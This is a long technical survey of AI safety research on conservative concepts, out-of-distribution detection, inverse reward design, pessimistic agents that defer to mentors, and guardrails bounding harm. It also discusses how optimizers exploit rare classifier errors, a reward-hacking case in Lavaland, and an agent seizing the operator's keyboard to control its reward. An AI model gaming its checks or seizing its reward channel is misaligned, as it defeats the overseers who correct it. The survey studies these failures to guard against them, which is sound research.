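The usual example is an AI that makes burritos. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* requires the result to be a real burrito that people can safely eat, not just something that looks like one. The designers show the system five burritos and five other objects, and by default the learner looks for a simple rule that separates the two groups. If none of the other objects contained botulinum toxin, nothing in the data favors a rule that forbids it, so a system that makes whatever its classifier calls a burrito may make a poisonous one. The designers could add a burrito laced with botulinum as a negative example, but the learner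 might still accept ricin, and radioactive iodine after that, so they would have to think of every poison in advance. With a conservative concept, they would need only some ordinary burritos, which happen not to be poisonous, and a learner that accepts only things similar to them.

How close it should stay is harder to define. Suppose somebody has a set of numbers in mind and confirms that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it, while 4, 14 and 28 do not. Arbital's article lists four rules that fit:

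| Rule | How many numbers it accepts |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | Infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9 |
| Prime numbers from 3 to 19 | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 4 |

The first rule is the simplest, but it accepts 9 to the power 999, which shares little with the examples besides being odd. A system that prefers large numbers would choose that number or a larger one. The last rule accepts nothing beyond the examples. A conservative learner should choose one of the middle two, which are fairly simple and accept few numbers.

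The 2016 agenda by Taylor and colleagues makes the same point with a hypothetical system that has seen detailed scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. If the system accepts only exact matches to the scanned screwdrivers, it will conclude that it cannot make any, because it cannot copy one to the precision of the scan. Generative adversarial training, in which one network makes objects and a second tries to tell them from real examples, has a similar weakness. The second network may detect differences that the first cannot remove, such as a shade of paint that it cannot match with the paints available.

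Conservatism also has to apply to objects rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Arbital's article extends conservatism to plans, so that a conservative planner would prefer buying and cooking ingredients to building nanomachines that assemble a burrito.

Taylor and colleagues suggest defining a conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive, so the same computation could support both this hedge and ambiguity detection. A conservative burrito maker drops a doubtful design and makes a plainer one, whereas a system with ambiguity detection would refer it to a human. Only a system that chooses its own cases can avoid doubtful ones in this way, and a program that reads medical scans has to deal with whichever patient comes in.

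Readers of the Arbital article asked whether a conservative concept was just a classifier with a heavy penalty for false positives. One reply was that every classifier is supposed to avoid false positives, and that the difficulty lies in training data that are ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. A penalty applies only to errors made during training, so if no training example contains poison, a rule that accepts poison is not penalized, whether the penalty is set to 1 or 100.

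### Why a low error rate is not enough

Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one candidate in a million. That error rate would be excellent for sorting a few thousand objects, but a system that searches through a billion designs will find about 1,000 bad ones that pass.

If a million of the billion designs are real burritos, a random choice among the accepted designs will be bad only about one time in a thousand. But an optimizer searching for the cheapest design that passes may well select one of the 1,000 wrongly accepted designs, because a real burrito needs beans and a tortilla and an object that merely passes for one does not. Nearly everything the system makes could then be bad, even though the classifier's error rate is still one in a million.

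To keep the expected number of bad designs from rising, a classifier's error rate has to fall as fast as the number of designs searched grows. Cutting the error rate to one in a billion leaves an average of one bad design in a search of a billion, and about a 63 percent chance of at least one if the errors are independent. Searching a trillion designs at that error rate brings the average back to 1,000.

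Telling the system to maximize the classifier's own confidence is worse still. Taylor and colleagues point to adversarial examples, inputs that make a classifier confidently wrong. Training on known adversarial examples leaves others undiscovered, and people may struggle to label the weird ones correctly. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) describes an equivalent problem with human attackers, who can find a single misclassified input and submit it over and over, making the classifier's average accuracy irrelevant. The same can happen without an attacker, because an optimizer will keep producing its best-scoring design even if that design is misclassified.

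Arbital's article considers a rule that would treat a design as exceptional, and so not conservative, if it is the only otherwise conservative design with the special property the system is searching for. A strange problem with this rule is that anything the system plans is already special because the system planned it.

### Sampling from ordinary burritos

Another response is to imitate real burritos instead of searching for the best one. Taylor worked on this in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a post she wrote before co-writing the agenda. The system studies real burritos, learns a probability distribution b over arrangements of atoms, and has a nanofactory print one drawn at random from b. If b is accurate, the result should be about as safe as any other burrito.

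Drawing from b can become dangerous when the factory cannot print every burrito. Let F be the set of burritos it can print, and suppose the procedure draws from b but keeps only members of F. If every burrito in F contains hostile nanomachines, the procedure is certain to print one, because b gives such burritos a tiny but nonzero probability.

Taylor measures this danger in "bits of unnaturalness", the negative logarithm of the probability that a natural burrito falls in F. If one natural burrito in 1,024 is printable, the measure is 10 bits. For a general distribution g, it is the logarithm of the largest ratio g(x)/b(x) over all burritos x. If the measure is u bits, no burrito is more than 2^u times as likely under g as under b. It follows that for any cost c that is never negative,

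E_g[c] ≤ 2^u · E_b[c].

At 10 bits, the expected harm is at most 1,024 times that of an ordinary burrito. The bound covers every poison without anybody having to list them, which is what the designers wanted. (Quantilizers, a kind of mild optimizer, rest on the same inequality.)

The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. A hundred independent burritos at 10 bits each add up to 1,000 bits, and a bound of 2^1000 is useless. Taylor also worried about paralysis, because any new way of cooking burritos will produce some that the old ways almost never did, and the measure does not distinguish harmless novelty from dangerous novelty.

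### Thresholds on a generative model

Learning a category from its members alone is called *one-class classification*. A common version uses a generative model, which learns the distribution of its training data and assigns a probability density to each new input. The system rejects any input whose density falls below a threshold. The idea dates to at least a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. It looks like a practical way to stay close to the examples.

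Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested the assumption that a generative model gives lower density to unfamiliar inputs. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of things such as dogs, trucks and horses. They then measured the density it gave to new photographs from the same set and to pictures of house numbers. The new photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the model gave the unfamiliar pictures a density roughly 2^3300 times higher.

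The whole distribution of scores had shifted, so outliers did not cause the effect. It was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. Two other types of generative model behaved the same way. A model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave handwritten digits higher scores than clothing. But a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs higher scores, so the effect does not run in both directions. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the unfamiliar data that receive higher scores as "simpler" than the training set.

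The discussion of Taylor's post had reached a similar conclusion about burritos. A reader suggested choosing burritos that are highly probable given good recipes. The reply was that under almost any distribution, the most probable individual burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, because specifying the atoms of a warm one takes an enormous amount of information.

A coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time shows why. Its most probable single sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet nobody will ever see it. Typical sequences have about 600 heads. Each is less probable than all heads, but there are vastly more of them. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore proposed using the distribution of likelihoods that the model produces to test whether inputs belong to its typical set. Their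 test caught the unfamiliar data in several of the cases where a density threshold had failed. However, an optimizer could probably defeat the test, because many very different objects share the same likelihood and it would only have to find one that scores in the normal range.

### Detectors that answer another question

Taylor and colleagues expected good anomaly detection to help with conservative concepts. Out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, has since become a large field. Its most popular methods examine either the confidence or the internal features of an ordinary classifier. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that small changes cannot fix these methods. Low confidence means the classifier cannot decide between the categories it knows, and unusual features mean the input looks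 odd in the respects the classifier has learned. But an object outside all of those categories may cause neither.

In one experiment, a network learned to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95 percent accuracy. When it was then shown dogs, a detector based on its features scored 0.537, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, because the features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The network's training had not required it to distinguish the two. Similarly, training a system only to tell burritos from sandwiches does not require it to develop a feature for toxins.

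Detectors based on confidence also did badly. With the threshold set to accept 95 percent of familiar images, they failed to flag more than 60 percent of unfamiliar ones on average across 14 image models. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they missed over 90 percent of the inputs from two other datasets.

Li, Lu and colleagues went through the usual remedies:

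- *Larger models.* The largest they tested, pretrained on internet-scale data, still left an error of over 5 percent on a difficult set of images that no detector using its features could have removed.
- *An "anything else" category.* They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It recognized bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters or mice.
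- *Training for uncertainty on sample outliers.* This improved detection on most benchmarks, but cost over 10 percent in accuracy on familiar objects seen under changed conditions.
- *Measuring disagreement among plausible models.* Detection got worse as the training data grew, because the plausible models converged and became confident about foreign inputs too.

The last result is a problem for the agenda's suggestion that a conservative concept could consist of whatever is unambiguously positive. If all the plausible classifiers have learned the same few features, they will all classify a poisoned burrito as positive, and the concept will include it.

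Some of the criticism matters less for conservative concepts than for detection in general. Li, Lu and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector flags a familiar but ambiguous picture, but rejecting such a picture is acceptable for a conservative system. The serious failures are the foreign objects that a detector misses, and a stricter threshold will not catch those that look more typical than most real members of the category.

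### What theory allows

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when any algorithm could learn to detect data from outside the categories it was trained on. One-class classification is the special case with a single familiar category. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best achievable as the number of training examples grows, for every permitted combination of familiar and foreign data. Learnability is impossible in general if familiar and foreign data can overlap. Even if they never overlap, a standard type of neural network can learn the task only when the number of possible inputs is finite. Small digital photographs meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible images, so the result offers little practical reassurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a detector to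 work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. Their main procedure amounts to a formal conservative concept, although they do not use the term. It accepts an input only if the input is not foreign under any scenario that fits the examples seen so far. It therefore never accepts a foreign input, as long as the true scenario is among those considered. This is much better than a low error rate, because a search through a trillion candidates can find even very rare mistakes.

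This procedure can reject many good cases. Suppose the designers know that every foreign object differs from every real burrito by more than some distance τ. The procedure then accepts exactly those objects that lie within τ of an example. If burritos differed only in weight, τ were 20 grams and the examples weighed 200 and 300 grams, the system would accept weights of 180 to 220 and 280 to 320 grams. It would refuse to make a 250-gram burrito until it had seen an example within 20 grams of that weight. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that, with such a separation, the procedure eventually rejects good cases only rarely as it sees more examples. If the familiar region also has a bounded size, the designers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Knowing only that familiar and foreign cases never overlap, without a minimum distance between them, is not sufficient.

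The number of examples needed can be very large. If burritos vary evenly and independently in 20 features, each over a range of ten times τ, covering them all takes at least 5^20 examples, or about 95 trillion. A more basic problem is that the separation may not exist. A lethal dose of botulinum toxin weighs far less than a gram, so by most measures a poisoned burrito is closer to a safe one than two safe ones are to each other.

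### Abstaining while somebody searches for mistakes

A classifier that may abstain can be conservative in both directions, answering only when it is sure. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest to test whether such a classifier could withstand people trying to fool it. A defender submits a program that labels any image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the full code and the trained model, and may submit any image, whereas most earlier research had limited them to small changes to an existing picture. The defender loses if the program even once labels an image "bicycle" when all the human judges agree that it clearly shows a bird. The program may abstain on every hostile image, but it must correctly label at least 80 percent of a set of normal pictures, so it cannot win by always abstaining. Half of the prize pool was for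 the first defense to last 90 days.

These rules are close to MIRI's standard of zero significant mistakes, and they put the search where the agenda expected it. In one respect they are easier than the burrito problem, because attackers can only use clear pictures of birds and bicycles. A program isn't penalized for calling a patch of colored static a bird, but a burrito maker with the same weakness could make something nothing like a burrito and count it as one.

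Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some guarantees are possible even when an adversary chooses the test cases freely. Their method needs the ability to abstain and also an advance look at the unlabeled cases. It works as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labeled examples.
2. Look for an alternative classifier that agrees with it on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new cases.
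3. Reject every input on which the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no such alternative remains.

Examining the new cases together exposes an attacker who repeats one successful trick, because the copies form a suspicious cluster. The designers of a burrito maker could likewise compare a batch of its proposed designs with ordinary burritos. If the true rule belongs to the known set, the method guarantees a low error rate on the new cases, though not zero errors, and rarely rejects normal ones. If the designs have nothing in common with the training examples, it may reject all of them.

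Research in 2026 measured the tradeoff between abstentions and mistakes more exactly for cases that arrive one at a time. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) describes a setting in which each case is either an ordinary random draw or one that an adversary has inserted, and the learner does not know which. The learner is penalized for wrong answers and for abstaining on ordinary cases, but not for abstaining on inserted ones. In *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026) show that if the learner knows the distribution of ordinary cases, its mistakes over T rounds grow only as d·log T, where d measures the complexity of the possible rules. If it does not know the distribution, and the adversary cannot adapt to its answers, the best rate that balances mistakes against abstentions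 is √(dT). If d is 10 and T is a million, these rates give about 140 and 3,200 mistakes respectively, ignoring constant factors.

### Typical in which respects?

All these methods assume that someone has already decided which similarities matter. Stuart Armstrong challenged this assumption in his reply to Taylor, *the radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*. Suppose a burst of cosmic radiation slightly raises the amount of carbon-14 in food while the system is studying burritos. The radiation has faded by the time the system starts making its own. Ordinary burritos now have less carbon-14 than any of the examples, so they count as infinitely unnatural.

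Suppose also that some training burritos contained bits of tin foil, so the system has learned that metal content varies. It could fill a burrito with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon until the old level of radioactivity returns. This burrito is more natural than a plain one by Taylor's measure. Armstrong admits that the story is contrived. His general point is that ordinary methods will not reproduce an accidental feature shared by the examples, while a powerful optimizer can.

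A simpler version of the problem appears whenever designers choose a measurement scale. Suppose the natural logarithms of burrito weights follow a bell curve centered on the logarithm of 300 grams, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The density peaks at 300 grams on the logarithmic scale but at about 234 grams on the ordinary scale, and neither scale is wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues raise the same objection to using density as a sign of familiarity, and add that the choice among definitions of typicality "can be arbitrary".

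In the agenda, Taylor and colleagues propose letting a network find the important features by compressing the examples, but they warn that the compression may have adversarial examples of its own. They are also unsure whether conservative concepts are a natural kind, that is, whether anything unites them beyond people's intuitions about what is cautious. Armstrong's example suggests that a concept is conservative only relative to a list of relevant features. If so, the designers still have to specify part of what they value, though probably much less than they would need to fully define a good burrito.

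In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano (2016) argued that designers should leave conservatism, like most of Yudkowsky's subproblems, to ordinary learning. He felt hopeless about getting a system to extend "burrito" to new cases in the intended way, and preferred to define a burrito as whatever a capable judge would accept given enough time. If "definitely a burrito" is an easy concept to learn, a system that optimizes for the judge's approval will learn it without help and stick to it. Yudkowsky doubted that such a judge could recognize every poison. Christiano replied that the judge only needs to be somewhat more capable than the cook, which is feasible because it can check a small sample. If it examines 1 percent of the burritos and uses 50 times the cook's resources on each, total resource use rises by only half. This is a good answer for mistakes that people survive and can learn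 from, but a weaker one if the first bad burrito is a catastrophe, since 99 percent of burritos go out unexamined.

### What conservatism leaves out

A system that stays close to its examples will also miss good things that nobody has tried. Recent theory on text generation measures this loss in an abstract setting. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) studies a game in which an opponent picks a language, meaning a set of strings, from a known infinite list and reveals its members one by one. The generator sees only positive examples, as in the burrito problem. After some point, every new string it produces must belong to the language.

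They prove that a generator can always do this, although it generally cannot identify the language the opponent picked. Their algorithm keeps narrowing the set it draws from, which *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) calls a "conservative strategy". The algorithm satisfies the wording of MIRI's standard, no significant mistakes "after a certain period", but neither the generator nor its operators could determine when that period was over.

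The loss of variety is partly avoidable. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) found that validity and breadth inherently conflict under the definitions of breadth then in use. Under a later definition based on averages, a generator can stay valid and cover half of the language, the best possible guarantee. But *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) shows that for some lists of languages, every valid generator must leave arbitrarily large stretches almost empty. A cautious system could therefore be quite varied overall and still miss a whole region of useful options.

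This hardly matters for burritos, but it does for the agenda's opening example, a cure for Parkinson's disease, which would have to differ from every existing treatment. The designers could allow a new drug but insist on conservative methods for finding it, such as established laboratory procedures. They would then have to decide which parts of a plan may be new, which is the problem of relevant features again. Arbital's article suggests that the system could flag an unusual step to the user when no ordinary plan is as good. This restores much of the lost usefulness, but it requires a person who understands the step.

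### Who took it up

Almost nobody studied conservative concepts under that name, and discussion of them stayed mostly on Arbital and a few alignment forums. Armstrong moved on to the opposite approach, concept extrapolation, which he explained on the podcast AXRP (2022). The machine learning research developed from other concerns, such as fraud, medical errors and self-driving cars. Brown and colleagues cite no work from MIRI, even though Christiano was a co-author, and Li, Lu and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but not MIRI's agenda. The most similar idea in later safety research applies to actions instead of objects. A pessimistic agent assumes the worst about any action whose value its experience leaves uncertain.

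## Planning for the worst case and asking for help

A robot that has noticed an ambiguity can choose the plan that turns out least badly if the worst remaining interpretation is true, or it can ask a human. It can also combine the two and ask only when caution leaves it no good option. These choices require some measure of how plausible the remaining interpretations are, so most of the methods below start from a probability distribution over possible goals or possible worlds. Several of the methods come with proofs, which rest on quite different assumptions.

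### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Alice, an engineer, wants a robot that drives to a target quickly and prefers dirt to grass. She writes a reward function that works well in landscapes of dirt and grass but doesn't properly account for lava, because she never thought of it. A robot that maximizes the function literally will drive through lava whenever that is the shorter route.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, proposed that the robot treat Alice's function as evidence about what she wants, to be read in light of the environments she had in mind. Suppose the true reward for a route ξ is a weighted sum of its features, w\*·φ(ξ), where the features might count the cells of each terrain. Alice writes down proxy weights w̃ while thinking of a training environment M̃. The method assumes that she is likelier to write a given proxy the better the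 resulting behavior is by her true standards:

P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*·φ(ξ)]).

The expectation is over the routes that a robot optimizing w̃ would take in M̃. The number β stands for Alice's skill. At zero her proxy carries no information, and at high values she almost always writes one of the best proxies available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that any particular weights w are the true ones:

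P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Here φ̃ is the average feature count of those routes, and Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written.

No route in M̃ crosses lava, so the lava entry of φ̃ is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava drops out of both the numerator and Z(w). The robot becomes fairly sure that Alice dislikes grass, but seeing her function doesn't change its beliefs about lava.

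The robot still has to plan with these beliefs. Suppose each step reduces its reward by 1, and it thinks three possible values for a lava cell are equally likely. One route takes 6 steps and crosses two lava cells, and the other takes 10 steps and goes around the lava.

| Route | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth +5 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | −16 | −6 | +4 | −6 | −16 |
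| Around it | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |

A robot that maximizes average reward across the possible reward functions drives through the lava. Averaging this way amounts to planning with a single mean reward function, so tracking the uncertainty doesn't help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy reward for each environment and then combines them. It plans with the mean for simplicity and acknowledges this drawback.

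Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead drew a sample of weights from the distribution and had the robot choose the route with the best worst case:

ξ\* = argmax over ξ of min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ).

They also tried taking the minimum separately at every step, which is more cautious because each step can have its own worst case. This worked much better. They suspected that with a limited sample, the per-step minimum works even if one set of weights heavily penalizes lava and another heavily penalizes something else, whereas a minimum over the whole route needs a single set that heavily penalizes everything.

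The action that worst-case planning picks can depend on the reference point used to measure reward. Suppose hypothesis A values two actions at 5 and 1, and hypothesis B values them at 2 and 3. The worst cases are 2 and 1, so the robot picks the first action. If the designers instead measure rewards relative to the second action, the first is worth 4 or −1 and the second is worth 0 under both hypotheses, so the robot picks the second. This change shouldn't affect the choice, because only differences in reward matter to what a robot should do under a given hypothesis. The designers therefore have to choose a reference point. In preliminary tests, the average features from the training environment worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

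The main experiments used a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava. In the easy version, the robot had a feature for each terrain, including lava. In the hard version, it had only 50 sensor readings per cell and no built-in lava detector. The cautious robot drove into lava less often than the literal one in both versions. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which lava produced the same reading as the target on one sensor and the same reading as grass on the other. The two sensors had always agreed in training, so a reward based on either fitted Alice's proxy equally well. The robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors.

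The method did worse when the proxy was built on the output of a terrain classifier. The classifier had to call each lava cell dirt, grass or target, and any that it labeled "target" looked attractive before the robot reasoned about Alice. The method also assumes that the true reward is at least approximately among the candidates, which were all linear in the features. If the features were the red, green and blue values of each cell, probably no candidate would be close to the true reward.

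The robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. It would steer around a giant pot of gold on the test map if Alice had never mentioned it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought the remedy was to use the distribution to choose follow-up questions for the designer, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method in this way. Their paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* but not MIRI's agenda.

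### The pessimistic agent

Alice's robot knew how its world worked and was unsure what she wanted. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, studied an agent that observes its rewards but is unsure how the world will respond to its actions. It has a mentor, who may be a human or a policy already known to be safe, and who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent does the following:

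1. It updates the probability of every world model in a countable set, using everything it has observed.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until together they hold more than a fixed share p of the total probability. With p at 0.95, the agent is "95% pessimistic".
3. For each policy it could follow, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts. This is the policy's pessimistic value.
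4. It selects the policy with the highest pessimistic value.
5. It draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, the mentor acts instead.

Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent will take the better action more than half the time in the long run.

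Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of disaster. If p is close enough to 1, then with high probability the agent will never cause E for the first time, so E will not happen unless the mentor causes it first. Nobody has to define E for the agent, or even be able to recognize it when it happens.

The proof depends on a world model, μ_E, that behaves identically to the true world μ until E happens, after which every reward is zero forever. No observation before E can therefore make μ_E less probable relative to μ. As long as μ_E is among the models the agent consults, any policy that would cause E right away has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then takes some other action, and if every alternative is also worth zero, it defers.

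The probability that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − p) / P(μ_E), where p is the agent's level of pessimism and P(μ_E) is the prior probability of the model that contains the disaster. If that prior is one in a thousand, an agent that is 99.999 percent pessimistic fails with a probability of at most 1 percent. An agent that is 99 percent pessimistic gets no guarantee, because the formula gives 10 and a probability can't exceed 1. Cohen and Hutter note that designers could improve these bounds by having the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the agent starts with more probability on the true model.

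This is close to what the designers of the burrito maker wanted, a way to rule out poisons that nobody had listed, but it also rules out much else. The theorem applies equally to a first catastrophe and a first cure for Parkinson's disease. If the corresponding models have similar prior probabilities, a level of pessimism that prevents one will prevent the other unless the mentor takes the decisive step. The agent is not completely paralyzed, because the guarantee covers one event at a time and requires p to rise as P(μ_E) falls. At any fixed p, some new events are too improbable in the prior for the agent to avoid.

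The theorem assumes that the true world is in the set of models and that a program can check for E within the same computational limits as the models. The first assumption is far weaker than the one behind KWIK learning, where designers had to list the right hypothesis. Here the set can include every world model a computer could in principle simulate, although nobody can compute with a set that large.

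Pessimism might also help when the reward itself is ambiguous. If an operator rates the agent by typing a number, the agent's experience fits equally well with reward being the number typed at the keyboard and with reward being the operator's satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps both models, and seizing the keyboard has a low value under the satisfaction model. Cohen and Hutter present this only as an informal argument and advise readers to hold reassuring arguments to a higher standard than worrying ones.

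### Learning where mistakes are permanent

No algorithm can guarantee that an agent avoids irreversible mistakes if it has no prior knowledge and cannot ask for help. Suppose that in one world, action a gives a reward of 1 each round, while taking action b even once leads to a state with no reward forever. In a second world, the two actions are swapped. The agent can't tell which world it is in before it acts, and a single wrong action ends its reward permanently. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) calls such states traps. Most earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning assume either that there are no traps or that the agent can start again after each failure. Kosoy points out that algorithms of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter.

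Her agent has an extra action, delegation, which lets an advisor act in its place. Each of its hypotheses describes both how the world works and what the advisor does in it. From time to time the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current probabilities and follows the best policy for it. It permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a cutoff. Before each action it checks the remaining hypotheses, and it delegates if any of them implies that the advisor would *never* take this action in this state.

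The method relies on Kosoy's assumption that the advisor never enters a trap and takes the best action with a probability above some ε. Any action the advisor sometimes takes must therefore be safe, and the best action is always among these. An advisor who finds the best action only one time in ten is still good enough for the agent to approach the best possible performance.

Over H rounds, the agent's total loss compared with the best policy grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations at most in proportion to H^(1/4). For 10,000 rounds, these factors are 1,000 and 10. But both bounds also grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 hypotheses multiply each by 1,000 or more. The bounds are therefore informative only when the number of rounds is enormous. The proof also covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions.

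A real agent hardly ever sees exactly the same state twice. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations and drops the Bayesian approach. In its setting, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. It never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. The share of rounds in which it asks must approach zero over time.

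Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent that keeps its requests this low is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would. An example shows why. Situations are points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. Which one is safe varies at random, so advice about one section doesn't help in the others. An agent that has asked about only a few sections guesses wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds the small risks add up, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in a million.

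The positive result needs two assumptions to exclude such cases. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough for an ordinary algorithm to learn when mistakes are harmless. The second, which Plaut and colleagues call "local generalization," is that an action the mentor recommended in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as what the mentor would choose there. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent then finds the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks for help again.

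The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes low, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. As the number of rounds grows, the agent's *total* extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks to zero. This is much stronger than a low average risk, which would allow one disaster in a long enough run.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that essentially the same method also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor, even with permanent mistakes and infinitely many states. This matters because an agent could avoid catastrophe and still be useless. Their proof compares the agent's whole history with the one the mentor would have had from the same start. Many earlier guarantees only cover how well an agent does from wherever it has ended up, so an agent already stuck in a trap counts as a success.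 Plaut and colleagues put Cohen and Hutter's earlier work on agents with a mentor in that group. The pessimistic agent's performance result is also of this kind, and its protection against ending up in a bad place comes from the separate theorem about new events.

| Work | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | What the human must be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | With high probability, the agent never causes a given new event; in the limit it matches the mentor | The true world is in a countable set of models; pessimism is high enough for that event | Safe with respect to the event; follows a policy in a countable set |
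| Kosoy | Average loss against the best policy goes to zero, with few delegations | Finitely many hypotheses, states and actions, with the truth among them | Never enters a trap; takes the best action with probability above ε |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor goes to zero, as does the rate of requests | Learnable class of policies; local generalization; exact measurement of similarity | May be imperfect, but the agent is only about as safe as the mentor |
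| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Average reward approaches the mentor's, and the rate of requests goes to zero | As in 2024, with fully observed states | May be imperfect, but the agent is only promised the mentor's level of reward |

The 2025 paper lists the original KWIK paper among the theoretical work on acting cautiously when uncertain. Unlike a KWIK learner, the newer agents can make small mistakes without failing the entire run.

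### Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning

Machine learning researchers developed another kind of pessimism to solve a practical problem in *offline* reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past decisions, such as hospital data or driving logs, and cannot try anything itself. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. For actions that never occur in the record, the network's estimate is a guess. As with any noisy estimates, picking the highest favors guesses that are too high, and the agent can't correct them by trying those actions and observing the results.

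Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the usual training objective. For each recorded state, a common version of the penalty is

log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action),

where the sum runs over all actions. The first term is a smooth version of the maximum. Suppose the recorded action has an estimate of 5 and an untried one has an estimate of 9. The penalty is about 4.0, and if training pushes the untried action's estimate down to 3, the penalty falls to about 0.1. Untried actions thus lose their appeal unless the data support them.

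The aim was a policy that performs well when somebody finally deploys it, and the method takes the recorded rewards as correct. It therefore offers no direct protection against a misspecified goal. It does keep the agent near behavior that people have already tried, which may happen to avoid the regions where a proxy breaks down. (Ensembles of reward models apply a similar caution to the reward itself in language model training.)

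Worst-case methods in reinforcement learning are much older than either line of research. Cohen and Hutter trace them to a 1994 algorithm by Heger that maximizes the worst possible return, however unlikely that return is. They also cite a 2003 finding by Gaskett that such extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent instead uses the *expected* reward under the worst plausible model, so known small risks do not stop it.

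### Bounding the probability of harm

A pessimistic agent plans its own actions around a worst case. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same kind of worst case to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks another system's action if the risk of harm is too high. Cohen also designed the pessimistic agent, and the paper's central theorem is a variant of a result he and others had published.

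Suppose a committee is considering an action, and the acceptable risk of harm is 1 percent. Its members hold three different theories of the world, one of which is true. Theory A has a 90 percent probability of being true and predicts a 0.1 percent chance of harm. Theory B has a 9 percent probability and predicts a 0.5 percent chance. Theory C has a 1 percent probability and predicts a 50 percent chance. The weighted average is about 0.64 percent, so a guardrail that uses the average would allow the action, even though the chance of harm is 50 percent if theory C is true.

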